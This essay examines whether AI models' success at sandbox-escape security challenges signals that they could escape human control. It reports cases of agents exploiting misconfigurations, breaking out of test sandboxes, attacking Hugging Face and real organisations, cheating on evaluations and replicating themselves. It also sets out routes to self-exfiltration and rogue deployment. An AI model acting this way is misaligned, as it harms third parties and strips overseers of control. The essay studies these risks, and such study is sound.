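# Whether success at security challenges signals that AI models could escape human control

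## Sandboxes and security challenges

AI companies and government institutes test new AI models' computer security skills, partly to learn how much a model could help an attacker. In many of these tests, a model works inside a closed computing environment, called a sandbox, and has to get past a deliberately weakened barrier to find a hidden piece of text. The best models of 2026 pass nearly all the tests in one public set, where the barrier is itself a kind of sandbox. Some people take this as a warning that models will soon be able to escape their developers' control. Others reply that a barrier built for a test has little in common with the barriers a model would have to get past to escape.

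### Agents and why developers confine them

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program runs some of that text as commands, returns the results to the model and repeats this over many steps. *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, a University of Cambridge guide for the university's own software staff, describes coding agents as running commands, installing software, editing files and sending network requests, "all with only loose supervision". The machine where an agent does this often holds passwords and access keys for other systems. The agent can misuse them by mistake. It can also follow instructions hidden in a web page or file (prompt injection), and nobody has a reliable way to prevent that.

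A sandbox limits in advance the damage an agent can do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the approach as controlling what an agent can do instead of supervising what it does. For example, an agent cannot leak a password that never enters the sandbox (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). This holds whether a user, an attacker or the model causes the trouble. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) treats the agent itself as the adversary, because the designer of a sandbox does not need to know why an agent has turned hostile. Yet in Prasakis's informal survey of 68 users of coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox.

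Organisations that test models for dangerous skills have particular reason to be careful, since they ask the agent to do the things a sandbox should prevent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, publishes sandboxing software for such tests. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which AISI published in August 2025, distinguishes three kinds of restriction: on the tools an agent may use, on its access to the host (the machine on which the sandbox runs) and on its access to outside networks. The model runs outside the sandbox, and a control program, also outside, passes the model's commands in and the results back. The sandbox therefore confines the agent's actions, and a command that reaches the host does not move the model there.

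### Containers and virtual machines

The two most relevant techniques for building a sandbox differ in how they treat the kernel. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls every program's access to memory, files and hardware.

A container gives each application its own view of the operating system, so that the application "can only see and affect itself", according to *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*, a bulletin from the US standards agency (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017). All the containers on a machine share the host's kernel. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. A program called the hypervisor isolates the virtual machine from the host with help from the processor.

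A program can escape a container through a flaw in the shared kernel or because the container was given more privileges than it needed. In a virtual machine, the same kernel flaw gives the program control of only the virtual machine's own kernel, and the hypervisor still separates it from the host. The University of Cambridge guide rates the virtual machine as the materially stronger boundary. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre goes further, advising that a standard container is generally too weak to serve as a strong boundary alone and that a hypervisor should be the minimum. Large cloud providers mostly follow that practice, but much of the open-source software for agents still relies on plain containers, which are fast and work with existing tools.

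### The parts of a security challenge

The exercises come from hacking competitions between people, usually called capture the flag. The flag is a string of text that the organisers hide in a deliberately vulnerable system, and contestants prove they got in by producing it. OpenAI (2024) tested its o1-preview model on more than a hundred such tasks, from high-school to professional level. Some involved breaking into a web application, others defeating a cipher or taking a program apart to see how it worked.

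Marchand and colleagues, most of them at AISI, built SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks that each contain a planted weakness, ranging from a careless setting to a documented flaw in an outdated kernel. They wrote a working solution for every task to confirm that it could be solved. They left out zero-days, which are flaws unknown to those who could fix them, because these are open-ended and keep changing, whereas a fixed list allows a controlled measurement. A pass therefore shows that a model can find and use a planted weakness of a known kind, but not whether it could discover a new one.

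AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (March 2026) describes a test that uses a "sandbox-within-a-sandbox". The agent starts inside a container, with a command line and, in most tasks, full privileges within the container. The flag is in a file just outside. The agent is told that it is in a container and that the aim is to get out, but not where the weakness lies. Nobody monitors the run or tries to stop it, so the agent doesn't need to be stealthy. The container runs inside a virtual machine with no known weaknesses, so an agent that gets out of the container is still in a closed environment.

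A program scores each attempt by comparing the string the agent submits with the flag, and only an exact match counts. The score reliably shows whether the agent got the flag, but not how. While building the test, Marchand and colleagues found models reaching the flag by four unplanned routes. They closed these routes and examined the records of successful runs for others.

Every attempt also has a limit. In the main experiment, each model had five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens (words or fragments of words) per attempt; for some newer models the limit rose to 100 million. OpenAI gave o1-preview 12 attempts per task and up to 60 rounds of tool use in each. Models succeeded more often on SandboxEscapeBench when the limit was higher, so a model that fails at one limit may well pass at a higher one. Marchand and colleagues warn that repeated failures do not prove that a model cannot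 exploit a weakness.

### Testing with the refusals reduced

Commercial models are trained to refuse many harmful requests, and their developers usually add filters that monitor inputs and outputs. Both safeguards make it harder to measure skill. If a model refuses to attack the practice machine, the tester doesn't learn whether it would have succeeded.

SandboxEscapeBench made no attempt to coax models past their refusals. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, refused 4 of the 18 tasks at the outset. Phrases typical of a refusal appeared in about 46% of its runs, and it stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of the runs it failed. It also did markedly worse than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suspect that a change in training weakened its skills as an agent, but because it abandoned so many runs, the scores alone are not enough to distinguish lost skill from reluctance.

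For this reason, developers often test a version of the model that lacks the final safety training. OpenAI calls such versions "pre-mitigation" and keeps them for research. Its *o1 System Card*, the safety report released with the finished o1 model in December 2024, says the aim is to test the "worst known case". OpenAI still regards its results as a lower bound on the risk, because better prompts, further training or longer runs could reveal more capability.

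As a result, the model being tested is less likely to refuse than the one customers get, and it is sometimes monitored less closely. This makes sense for measuring ability, but it also means that trouble during a test is weak evidence about how the same model behaves in ordinary use. When OpenAI's agents got out of a test in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident. However, the least restrained versions of a model run inside the developer's own test systems, so those systems have to be secure.

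### Confinement before AI agents

Computer scientists worried about confining programs long before AI agents existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. Access controls can stop the program from reading files it isn't authorized to read, but not from passing on the data the customer has given it. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem, and listed ways the data might leak. The program could store the data until its owner next ran the program, write it to a file the owner could open, or encode it in the bill for its services. It could also vary how heavily it loaded the machine, which another program could observe. This last method uses a covert channel, which is a channel not intended to carry information.

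Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would solve the problem, but Lampson dismissed this rule as "quite impractical" because even an innocent-looking request to the operating system can leak information. The customer therefore has to trust the operating system, and its builders have to find and block every channel. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. Lipner wrote in a 1975 paper that closing the covert channel "seems to impose a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Portland State University lecture slides, 2007). Designers of agent sandboxes face a similar tradeoff, because an agent with no outside access is of little use, and any access it gets is a possible way out.

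Lampson's problem concerns data leaking from a program that stays where it is. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) considered whether the program itself might escape. They focused on artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human ability at most mental tasks, and assumed that an unsafe one might copy itself to other computers, falsify its tests or persuade its keepers to release it. They saw no reason to think that existing sandboxes could hold a system more intelligent than people, and they agreed with sceptics that containment is "not a long-term solution". They argued that it lets researchers test a system while they work on making it trustworthy.

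Babcock and colleagues graded containment by how much it burdens the researcher. Heavy containment should withstand any attack that seems even theoretically possible, for instance by restricting a system's output to a few yes-or-no answers. They expected that developers in a competitive field would not accept it. Medium containment adds modest burdens, such as specialised hardware or independent supervision in real time. Light containment is whatever is simple and convenient, such as virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes. All the containment used in today's security challenges, including nested virtual machines, would count as light on this scale. Babcock and colleagues thought light measures were worth having against weaker systems but unlikely to be enough against a superintelligent one.

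They searched a public database of software flaws and found critical ones from the previous two years in every major sandboxing product they looked at. They recommended stacking different kinds of barriers, so that no single flaw would breach them all, and adding alarms that go off when one layer fails. They also pointed out that disconnecting a laboratory from the internet does not stop the system being tested from tampering with the tests.

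### The broken challenge of 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI reported a small case of a model getting around a test. A pre-mitigation version of o1-preview was working on a capture-the-flag task, which OpenAI had designed to make the model find and exploit a flaw in software running in a separate container. Because of a bug in the test system, that container never started, so the task was impossible as set.

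The model could not connect to its target, so it searched for the target on the test network. It instead found a control interface for the containers on the host, which a misconfiguration had left accessible. It used this interface to find the broken container and briefly tried to repair it. When the repair failed, it started an altered copy of the container and read the flag from the copy's output.

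OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from its models, but in the same paragraph it saw "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and access. When the model found its goal blocked, it acquired control over part of the host and used that to reach the goal another way. Press coverage leaned towards the dramatic interpretation. ZME Science called the episode "unprecedented" and wrote that o1 had "hacked its own challenge".

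There are good reasons to take the calmer view. The model had instructions to break into a system and retrieve the flag, and it did so. Any competent administrator who found a server down would also have examined the network. OpenAI also said that its test system did not rely on the container or the virtual machine for security and had stayed secure throughout. Three months later, OpenAI did not observe such shortcuts when it tested the finished o1 on its security tasks.

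But nobody had planted this weakness. It was a mistake in a real system, outside the area the designers meant the model to reach, and the model exploited it without being prompted to look there. Marchand and colleagues cite the case as one reason for building a test of sandbox escape. They argue that awareness of its tools and surroundings is part of what makes an agent capable, and that the same awareness makes escape possible if the agent's goals are wrong or somebody has subverted its instructions. The 2024 model's behavior could be ordinary problem-solving in a badly configured test or an early sign of escape.

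## What counts as an escape

People use "escape" for very different events, so whether OpenAI's 2024 model came anywhere near escaping depends on what the word means. AISI counts a model as escaping when it gets out of a container in its test, even though a virtual machine still separates the model from any real system. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which coverage also called an escape. A photo caption in Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes the agents as escaping OpenAI's "control". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *AISN #78* is titled "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic".

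Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorted headlines about AI escapes into four kinds for people who run technology in schools. In the first, OpenAI's agents found a hole in their sandbox. In the second, Anthropic's agents went through an opening that people had left by mistake. In the third, which involved several coding tools, the agent stayed inside its sandbox, but a trusted program outside ran something the agent had written. The fourth came from a controlled study. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, prefer the term "loss-of-control incidents" for what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. That term avoids the image of a getaway but doesn't specify who lost control or what they lost control of.

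The image of an AI in a box dates back to at least 2002. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) cites two texts on "AI boxing" from that year, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. The imagined AI is all in one place, so it is either in the box or out of it. Today's agents have parts in several places. The weights, the numbers that make up the model, sit on servers that the developer owns or rents, while the agent's commands run in a sandbox, often on a different machine. The developer can therefore lose control of either the commands or the weights without losing control of the other.

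### Five events

| Event | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | An agent reaches systems outside the sandbox its operators meant it to stay in | An agent on a closed test network opens a page on the public internet |
| Break-in | An agent gains unauthorised access to someone else's system | An agent logs in to another company's database with a stolen password |
| Self-exfiltration | A model copies its own weights to computers its developer does not control | The weights arrive on a rented server that the developer knows nothing about |
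| Rogue deployment | A set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission, inside or outside the developer | An agent starts unrecorded copies of itself on the developer's own machines |
| Full escape | A model runs outside its developer's control in a way that people cannot readily end | Copies run in many places, and nobody can find them all |

A breakout crosses a boundary set by the agent's own operators, while a break-in crosses one that belongs to somebody else. An agent with permission to use the internet can break into a company without breaking out, and an agent can also get out of its sandbox and only read the news. The two often happen together. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier describes OpenAI's models as having broken out of their sandbox "and attacked another AI company", a breakout followed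 by a break-in.

The coding tools in Miner's list are a borderline case. The agent never left its sandbox, but something it wrote took effect outside. A sandbox is meant to prevent that, so it makes sense to count these cases as breakouts too.

Self-exfiltration of a model's weights achieves little by itself, because a copy does nothing until a person or program runs it on suitable hardware. In *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, Goedecke suggests that a model could get around this by publishing its weights for anyone to download and being so useful that people would pay to keep it running. Goedecke thinks it fair to call this escaping. Each copy's owner could switch it off, but nobody could switch off all the copies.

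The table's definition of a rogue deployment comes from the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, instead defines it as any deployment of a model in which the developer's safety measures are absent. Both definitions cover a model that secretly runs itself. Redwood's also covers a deployment where an employee skips the safety steps out of laziness, which METR's excludes because a person knows about it and chose it. METR's definition fits a discussion of escape better, because the worry there is about agents acting without any human's consent.

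Redwood treats a rogue deployment as a step towards a catastrophe, not the catastrophe itself. It argues that unless a model is far more capable than people, it would need many actions to do something like amass global power, and the safety measures could catch it at any of them. But starting a rogue deployment may take very few actions if the model already has access to its own weights, and after that the safety measures no longer apply to what it does.

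The word "readily" is important in the definition of full escape because people could stop almost any model if they accepted enough disruption, for instance by shutting down large parts of the internet. A model running on a single rented server has not fully escaped if the company that owns the server will turn it off on request. Full escape is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends as much on how well people can find and stop the model as on what the model can do.

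### Sourbut's taxonomy

In October 2026, Oliver Sourbut proposed similar distinctions for general readers in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. Sourbut worried that people using phrases like "broke out of containment" would talk past each other, overreacting to some events and underreacting to others. The post divides rogue activity into four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut judges that the first two have already happened, while the other two "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

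Sourbut begins with break-ins because they are the most familiar case. Criminals have long broken into other people's systems, by technical means or by trickery. They cause trillions of dollars in damage a year, but Sourbut considers the problem largely manageable because defenders keep finding and repairing flaws. A break-in by an AI agent adds to a problem that institutions already know how to handle, at least at its present scale, whereas they have no comparable experience with a full escape.

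Three of Sourbut's types match events in the table. The fourth, insider infiltration, is closest to a rogue deployment inside the developer. Exfiltration appears in the post's title but is not one of the four types. It is most naturally understood as a means to full escape.

The taxonomy doesn't address why AI systems do these things, so readers can use it without taking a view on their motives. That matters because the word "rogue" is disputed. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that it credits software with agency it lacks and lets companies avoid responsibility. Higgins also objects that people apply it to actions that were unexpected but not restricted. This is a reasonable objection to calling something a breakout, since an agent can't break out where nobody has set a boundary. It is a weaker objection to calling something a break-in, because the owner of a database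 decides who may enter it, regardless of what the agent's developer forbade.

Sourbut's judgement that only two of the four types have happened depends on the public record. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list that relies mostly on published reports, warns that there may be much more severe incidents that companies did not report or notice. The evidence that the first two types have happened is solid. For the other two, "hypothetical" means that there is no known case, and a successful infiltration is the sort of event that would be missing from such a list.

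### What "blackbox escape" adds

The phrase "blackbox escape" has no settled definition and no well-known source. In a black-box security test, the tester gets no description of how the target works inside. By extension, a blackbox escape is a breakout from a closed real environment whose design the model has not been shown.

Escaping a real environment differs from a security challenge in two ways. First, the model has to discover the barrier's design for itself, whereas the instructions in SandboxEscapeBench at least mention the container. Second, nobody knows whether there is a way out. The weaknesses in SandboxEscapeBench are deliberate, as *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) points out, so an agent that keeps looking will not be searching in vain. A real environment may have no weakness to find, and the agent cannot tell when to give up.

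The same benchmark has a barrier of the harder kind, the virtual machine that Marchand and colleagues put around each container. Getting out of that as well would be close to a blackbox escape, though not a perfect example, because the benchmark is public and the model's training data might describe its design. Real environments have the same complication, since their builders mostly use standard software with public documentation. A model therefore usually has some information about the parts, even when nobody has told it how they fit together.

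OpenAI's 2024 model made a minor breakout. It used a misconfiguration that nobody had planted, but it stayed within OpenAI's larger test system. The agents of July 2026 came much closer to a blackbox escape because they reached the internet through a flaw that was not part of any exercise.

### A model told that it is offline

The definitions are harder to apply when a stated barrier does not exist. In July 2026 Anthropic reported on security tests in which the instructions said that Claude had no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misconfiguration at Irregular, the company running the tests with Anthropic, and a misunderstanding between the two companies. According to Miner, Claude reached the working systems of three real organisations over six test runs.

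These incidents were clearly break-ins. Claude also broke out, in the sense that it reached systems its operators meant to keep it away from, but it had no barrier to defeat, so the incidents are no evidence that it could have defeated one. Fortune (2026) quotes a commentator who objects to calling such systems rogue, since in this case the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That explains how the attacks began better than why they continued, because in one incident Claude eventually recognised that a system was real and did not stop.

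Anthropic never lost the ability to switch Claude off, but before the first run started, Anthropic and Irregular had lost control of where Claude's commands could go. They could regain it by closing the connection. Anthropic also paused all its security tests and promised to check every route to the internet before running another. The three organisations had lost control of some of their own systems, which is harder to fix from outside. In one incident, a malicious program that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

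### A model on the internet whose weights stay behind

An agent may also get past a real barrier and reach the internet while its weights stay on servers that the developer can switch off, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Such an agent can act far away, but the model still produces every command on the developer's servers, so the agent stops if the developer stops the model.

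The developer has therefore lost control of what the agent does, but not of the model. This is a breakout, and also a break-in if the agent enters somebody else's system, but it is neither self-exfiltration nor full escape. If the developer started the agent, it isn't a rogue deployment in METR's sense either, because people had given the agent permission to run, though not to do what it went on to do.

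An off switch makes it easy to regain control, but only once somebody notices the need to use it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the first containment measures to July 20, when the attack was over a week old. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack had already wound down by then because many of the agents' runs had ended.

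Switching off the model doesn't undo what it has done, either, and nobody can take back data that has been copied. *Control Failure*, an analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, notes that the agents had set up part of their attack on public cloud services. Programs there can keep running after the model has stopped. Without the model, they can only follow the instructions they already have, so they are an ordinary security problem that the cloud companies can help solve.

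### A covert group that never leaves the company

An AI developer gives its agents a lot of work on its own computers, including work on the models themselves. Suppose some of these agents start more copies that nobody has authorised and nobody is watching. This is a clear case of a rogue deployment, though in everyday speech it would hardly count as an escape, since the weights stay on the developer's computers and no outside system is attacked. METR judged in early 2026 that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but not one that would be hard to remove.

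The company has lost control over some of its computing power, and possibly over the work that the covert agents can affect. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* argues that this can be substantially worse than self-exfiltration. A model that has copied itself to an outside server has to find its own computers, whereas one inside the company may have access to far more computing power and can interfere with important work there, possibly including the training of later models.

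Redwood's earlier post compares how hard each kind of escape is to prevent and to end. Copying weights out of a datacentre may be easy to detect, because the files are large and the developer can limit how much data leaves. An internal deployment may be much harder to prevent, because it sends nothing out. It is easier to end, because the developer knows where the datacentre is and can shut it all down, though at great expense.

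That advantage helps little if the company doesn't know it has a problem. Ritika Verma of the Institute for Security and Technology argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. A company is unlikely to shut down its datacentre on a vague suspicion. If the covert agents could also corrupt the tools for finding them, people might be unable in practice to end the deployment while still controlling the power supply. By the definition in the table, that would be a full escape, even though the model had never left the company.

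### A stolen model in criminal hands

In the last case, criminals copy the weights and run them on their own machines, perhaps after further training to remove the model's refusals. The model does nothing to escape, but the developer loses control of the weights and of every safeguard that depended on holding them. Redwood Research counts this as a rogue deployment because the safety measures are gone. Under METR's wording it may not count as one, because the thieves know about the deployment and permit it. That depends on whether permission must come from the developer or can come from anyone.

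When people steal a model's weights, control passes from one group of people to another, and the new group may be much more dangerous. This is not self-exfiltration, because people did the copying, and it is not a full escape as long as the thieves can turn the model off. A company that publishes its weights gives up much the same control on purpose, and few people would call that an escape. A theft is evidence about the thieves' skill and the developer's security, but it is not evidence about whether the model could have got out by itself.

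The developer is unlikely to regain control. The police may find the criminals and seize their machines, but they cannot be sure that no other copy exists. The one exception, which Redwood also describes, is when hackers get into a developer's systems but cannot take the weights out, and instead run the model there and use it remotely. The developer could then end the theft by shutting down its own machines, as it could with a covert deployment.

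The theft of a model could still lead to a full escape later. Thieves who let the model work as an agent with little supervision could lose control of it, and they would probably have weaker safeguards than its developer. If it then copied itself to machines they did not know about, neither the developer nor the thieves could easily stop it.

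## The argument from solved challenges to escape

An argument that starts from a solved security challenge and ends in full escape needs four premises:

1. Security challenges measure a real skill at breaching barriers.
2. The skill carries over to the barriers that developers rely on to contain their models.
3. Some model with the skill would try to get out, or would break out while pursuing another task.
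4. A model that got out could stay out of human control.

Each premise has some initial support. AISI found that advanced models reliably escape containers with common configuration mistakes when told to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, so models have used this skill successfully at least once against a barrier that wasn't built as an exercise. OpenAI describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, which suggests that a model may break out without being asked.

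The claim that an escaped model could stay out has the least support. Sourbut still classes full escape as hypothetical. To spread by itself, a model would need further abilities, including obtaining its own weights, installing itself on new machines and acquiring money or computing power. AISI built a separate set of tests, RepliBench, to measure these abilities.

Success at security challenges mainly shows what a model can do. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), distinguishes capability, whether a system can copy itself if it tries, from propensity, whether it seeks to. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the US think tank CSIS, makes a similar point about risk in general, that a model can be dangerous or misaligned without being both. An obedient model with excellent hacking skills could pass every challenge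 but would not leave its sandbox unless asked.

### The case its holders make

Jeffrey Ladish, who co-wrote Air, has publicly made much of this case. He directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI agents. Palisade follows capture-the-flag results, including a live contest in which AI agents solved 19 of 20 challenges, because hacking lets it measure agents against opponents and track their progress. It treats self-replication separately, as a key threshold for loss of control, because a model that can spread by itself is much harder to shut down. So Palisade doesn't consider success at challenges enough to show that a model could escape human control.

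In a podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), Ladish gave a reason to expect hacking skill to carry over from challenges to real systems. Hacking requires no laboratory or special equipment, so somebody who knows where a flaw is and how to use it has nearly everything an attack takes. Ladish thought AI would advance faster in hacking than in biology because experiments are cheap and feedback comes quickly. A practice network also runs much the same software as a real one, so what a model learns in practice should be of some use on a real network.

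Ladish's comments on the Hugging Face attack in ChinaTechNews' *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026), a republished AFP report, focused on control. The models understood that OpenAI did not want them to leave the sandbox and hack another company, Ladish said, "but they did it anyway". It looked to Ladish as if the model got out "before it even had a plan of what to do with internet access". Ladish called the pursuit of "freedom" almost predictable, because freedom helps a system pursue its goals, and expected containment to become harder as models get better at hiding what they do. These were early comments, and Booth (2026) noted in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* the same week that the public did not know what prompt the agents had received, how long they had run or whether they had worked together.

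The idea about freedom is a version of instrumental convergence, and OpenAI saw elements of this in its 2024 model. The Foundation for American Innovation applies it to the Hugging Face attack, describing greater ability and looser limits as "useful for almost any goal". On this account, a model could try to escape without any wish to be free. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a good score, the answers seemed to be on the internet, and the sandbox blocked their access. This makes the third premise much easier to accept, because the motive for escaping can be as ordinary as getting a good score.

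Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* suggests where such goals come from. Early language models learned to predict text and mostly imitated people. Developers then trained models to complete tasks such as coding and hacking, and this training could instil goals at several levels: to succeed at the current task, to repeat whatever worked before, and to gain capabilities that help with success in general. The post also gives reasons for calm: a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards, and it may have set up the environment badly. It cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as this one did, and a rogue AI that has left its servers and is acting to evade human control.

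Others argue from the trend. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked what people should expect of much more powerful models if a model at this level can't be contained. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of sandboxes before, and that the company had patched the holes but could not patch everything "a creative AI can do".

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit the security of technology companies and nuclear plants, drew a different lesson in the same article. She called sandboxes "notoriously insecure", and OpenAI's was not sealed, because its models could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often use an air gap, which physically disconnects a system from the internet. If Khlaaf is right, the breakout is evidence about how OpenAI built its sandbox as well as what its models can do,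 and a better sandbox might have contained them.

In the 2024 interview, Ladish thought defenders could probably contain even a system 50% better at hacking than the best human. They would use an air gap and enough layers of defence that the system couldn't get out even if it knew every flaw in the software. Ladish worried more that a system could persuade people to help it, and that strong security makes it very difficult to get work done. Sourbut notes that attackers have sometimes crossed air gaps with ingenuity or a little help. Still, on Ladish's view, the second premise depends on how much security developers are willing to accept, which can't be determined by testing the model alone.

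### Three strengths of conclusion

People who accept the four premises to different degrees can draw quite different conclusions from a solved challenge.

The boldest conclusion is that a model that solves the challenges will probably escape human control and stay free of it. This requires every premise to be very likely true of that model. None of the people quoted above draws this conclusion, though headlines about escaping AI can make it seem that someone has.

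A more modest conclusion is that success raises the probability of escape. This requires only that models able to breach a real sandbox pass the challenges more often than models that can't, and that the later premises are possible. The increase may be large or negligible, and a risk can double and remain tiny, so the claim means little without at least a rough estimate of the increase.

The most modest conclusion is that success removes one reason to think a model is safe. As long as a model fails to escape a badly configured container, its developer can say that it is unlikely to escape a well-built one. This is an inability argument, a claim that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to cause the harm in question. Once the model succeeds, the developer has to rely on other grounds, such as the strength of the real sandbox, the model's lack of inclination to leave, or the chance of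 catching it. The model's success doesn't refute those grounds, and they may be perfectly good.

### What a pass and a fail are worth

An example with invented numbers shows how these conclusions differ. Suppose that before any test, there is a 10% chance that a model can breach a given real sandbox. A model that can breach it passes the security challenge 90% of the time, while one that cannot breach it passes 30% of the time, because the challenge is easier than the real sandbox.

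Among 1,000 such models, 100 are able and 900 are not. Of these, 90 able models and 270 others pass the test, 360 in all. A pass therefore raises the chance that a model is able from 10% to 25% (90 of 360). Only 10 of the 640 models that fail are able, so a fail lowers the chance to about 1.6%.

A fail is stronger evidence of inability than a pass is of ability. Able models pass three times as often as unable ones (90% against 30%), so a pass multiplies the odds of ability by three. Unable models fail seven times as often as able ones (70% against 10%), so a fail divides those odds by seven. This is typical of a test that is easier than the task it stands for, because many models that can't do the task can still pass the test, while few that can do the task will fail it.

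Now suppose that models have improved until able ones always pass and unable ones pass 95% of the time. Of the 1,000 models, 955 pass, and 100 of these are able. A pass raises the chance that a model is able from 10% to only about 10.5%. With the challenge this saturated, scores are higher than ever but hardly separate models that can breach the real sandbox from models that can't. A fail would still show that a model is unable, but only 45 models fail.

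| Invented test | Able models pass | Unable models pass | Chance of ability after a pass | Chance of ability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 90% | 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Informative, but every model refuses half the time | 45% | 15% | 25% | 6.7% |
| Saturated | 100% | 95% | 10.5% | 0% |

The saturated test also shows that the weakest conclusion can hold when the middle one barely does. Once a model passes, its developer can no longer cite failure as strong evidence of safety, but the pass adds almost nothing to the estimated chance that the model could escape.

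The row on refusals matters because models do refuse. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 46 of 82 runs in the experiments by Air and colleagues. If able and unable models refuse equally often, a pass is still just as strong evidence of ability, since a model that refused did not pass. A fail is much weaker evidence of inability, because some able models fail without having tried. Testers can partly correct for this by leaving refusals out of the count, as Air and colleagues did, if they can recognise them. It is harder to detect a model that makes less effort without openly refusing.

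Failing this kind of test also doesn't show whether a model could escape without hacking, such as by persuading an employee or using a connection that somebody left open. The lack of any known full escape is weak evidence that models can't escape, because one may have gone unnoticed or no model may have tried yet. In the AXRP interview, Ladish made the second point about companies that see no sign of a break-in by a foreign state, since the state may not have tried yet.

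Cheating makes a pass harder to interpret. According to Fortune (2026), METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, tried to cheat so often in tests of how long it could work alone that METR could not confidently assess its abilities. If models can get the flag by cheating when they lack the skill being tested, a pass is weaker evidence of that skill. But a model that cheats unprompted has shown some tendency to ignore the limits of a task, which is relevant to whether it would break out. The same result can therefore weaken the case for the first premise and strengthen the case for the third.

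All these figures assume a 10% starting chance, which depends on the sandbox as much as on the model. Passing the informative test would raise the chance of breaking out from 0.1% to only 0.3% for a very strong sandbox, and from 50% to 75% for a weak one. A score alone therefore cannot give the probability that a model would break out, even assuming it tries.

### The weakest link

The general objection to the argument is that escape requires several steps, and the chance that all of them succeed can't be greater than the chance of the least likely one. If a model that got out had only a 1% chance of staying out, the chance of full escape by this route would be at most 1%, however well the model did at security challenges.

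The example above shows the effect if we add two more invented numbers: a 10% chance that an able model would break out, and a 10% chance that it could then stay out of control. Before the test, the chance of the whole sequence is 10% of 10% of 10%, or 0.1%. After a pass, it is 0.25%, which is two and a half times as high but still very low.

Air and colleagues found such a gap when they told models to break into a practice server and install a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, gained full control of the server in 64% of the runs it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19%. Models that broke in more often did not always produce more copies. One smaller Qwen model gained control in 81% of runs and produced a copy in 13%, while another gained control in 58% and produced a copy in 33%. These comparisons rest on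 31 and 48 runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Each server had a single easy flaw and no layers of defence, so the rates would presumably be lower against a defended target.

The argument needs further steps even after a model has made a working copy of itself. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites researchers who argued in 2025 that the ability to copy itself does not make a system dangerous in the real world. In their view, its autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools and networks matter far more.

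The objection is sound as far as it goes, but a step that is hard for one model may be easier for a later one. On the same exercise, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced a working copy in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81%. (They copied a Qwen model, since they had no access to their own weights.) An argument that rests on the difficulty of one step therefore needs new evidence about that step for each new model. The ceiling also applies only to escapes that depend on all four premises. For example, thieves might steal a model and later lose control of it, which would not require the model to have breached anything in its developer's sandbox.

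### Why multiplying the premises can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities of the four premises gives the chance that all are true only if the premises are independent, meaning that learning one is true leaves the others as likely as before. If each has a 50% chance, the product is about 6%, which seems reassuring but depends on that assumption.

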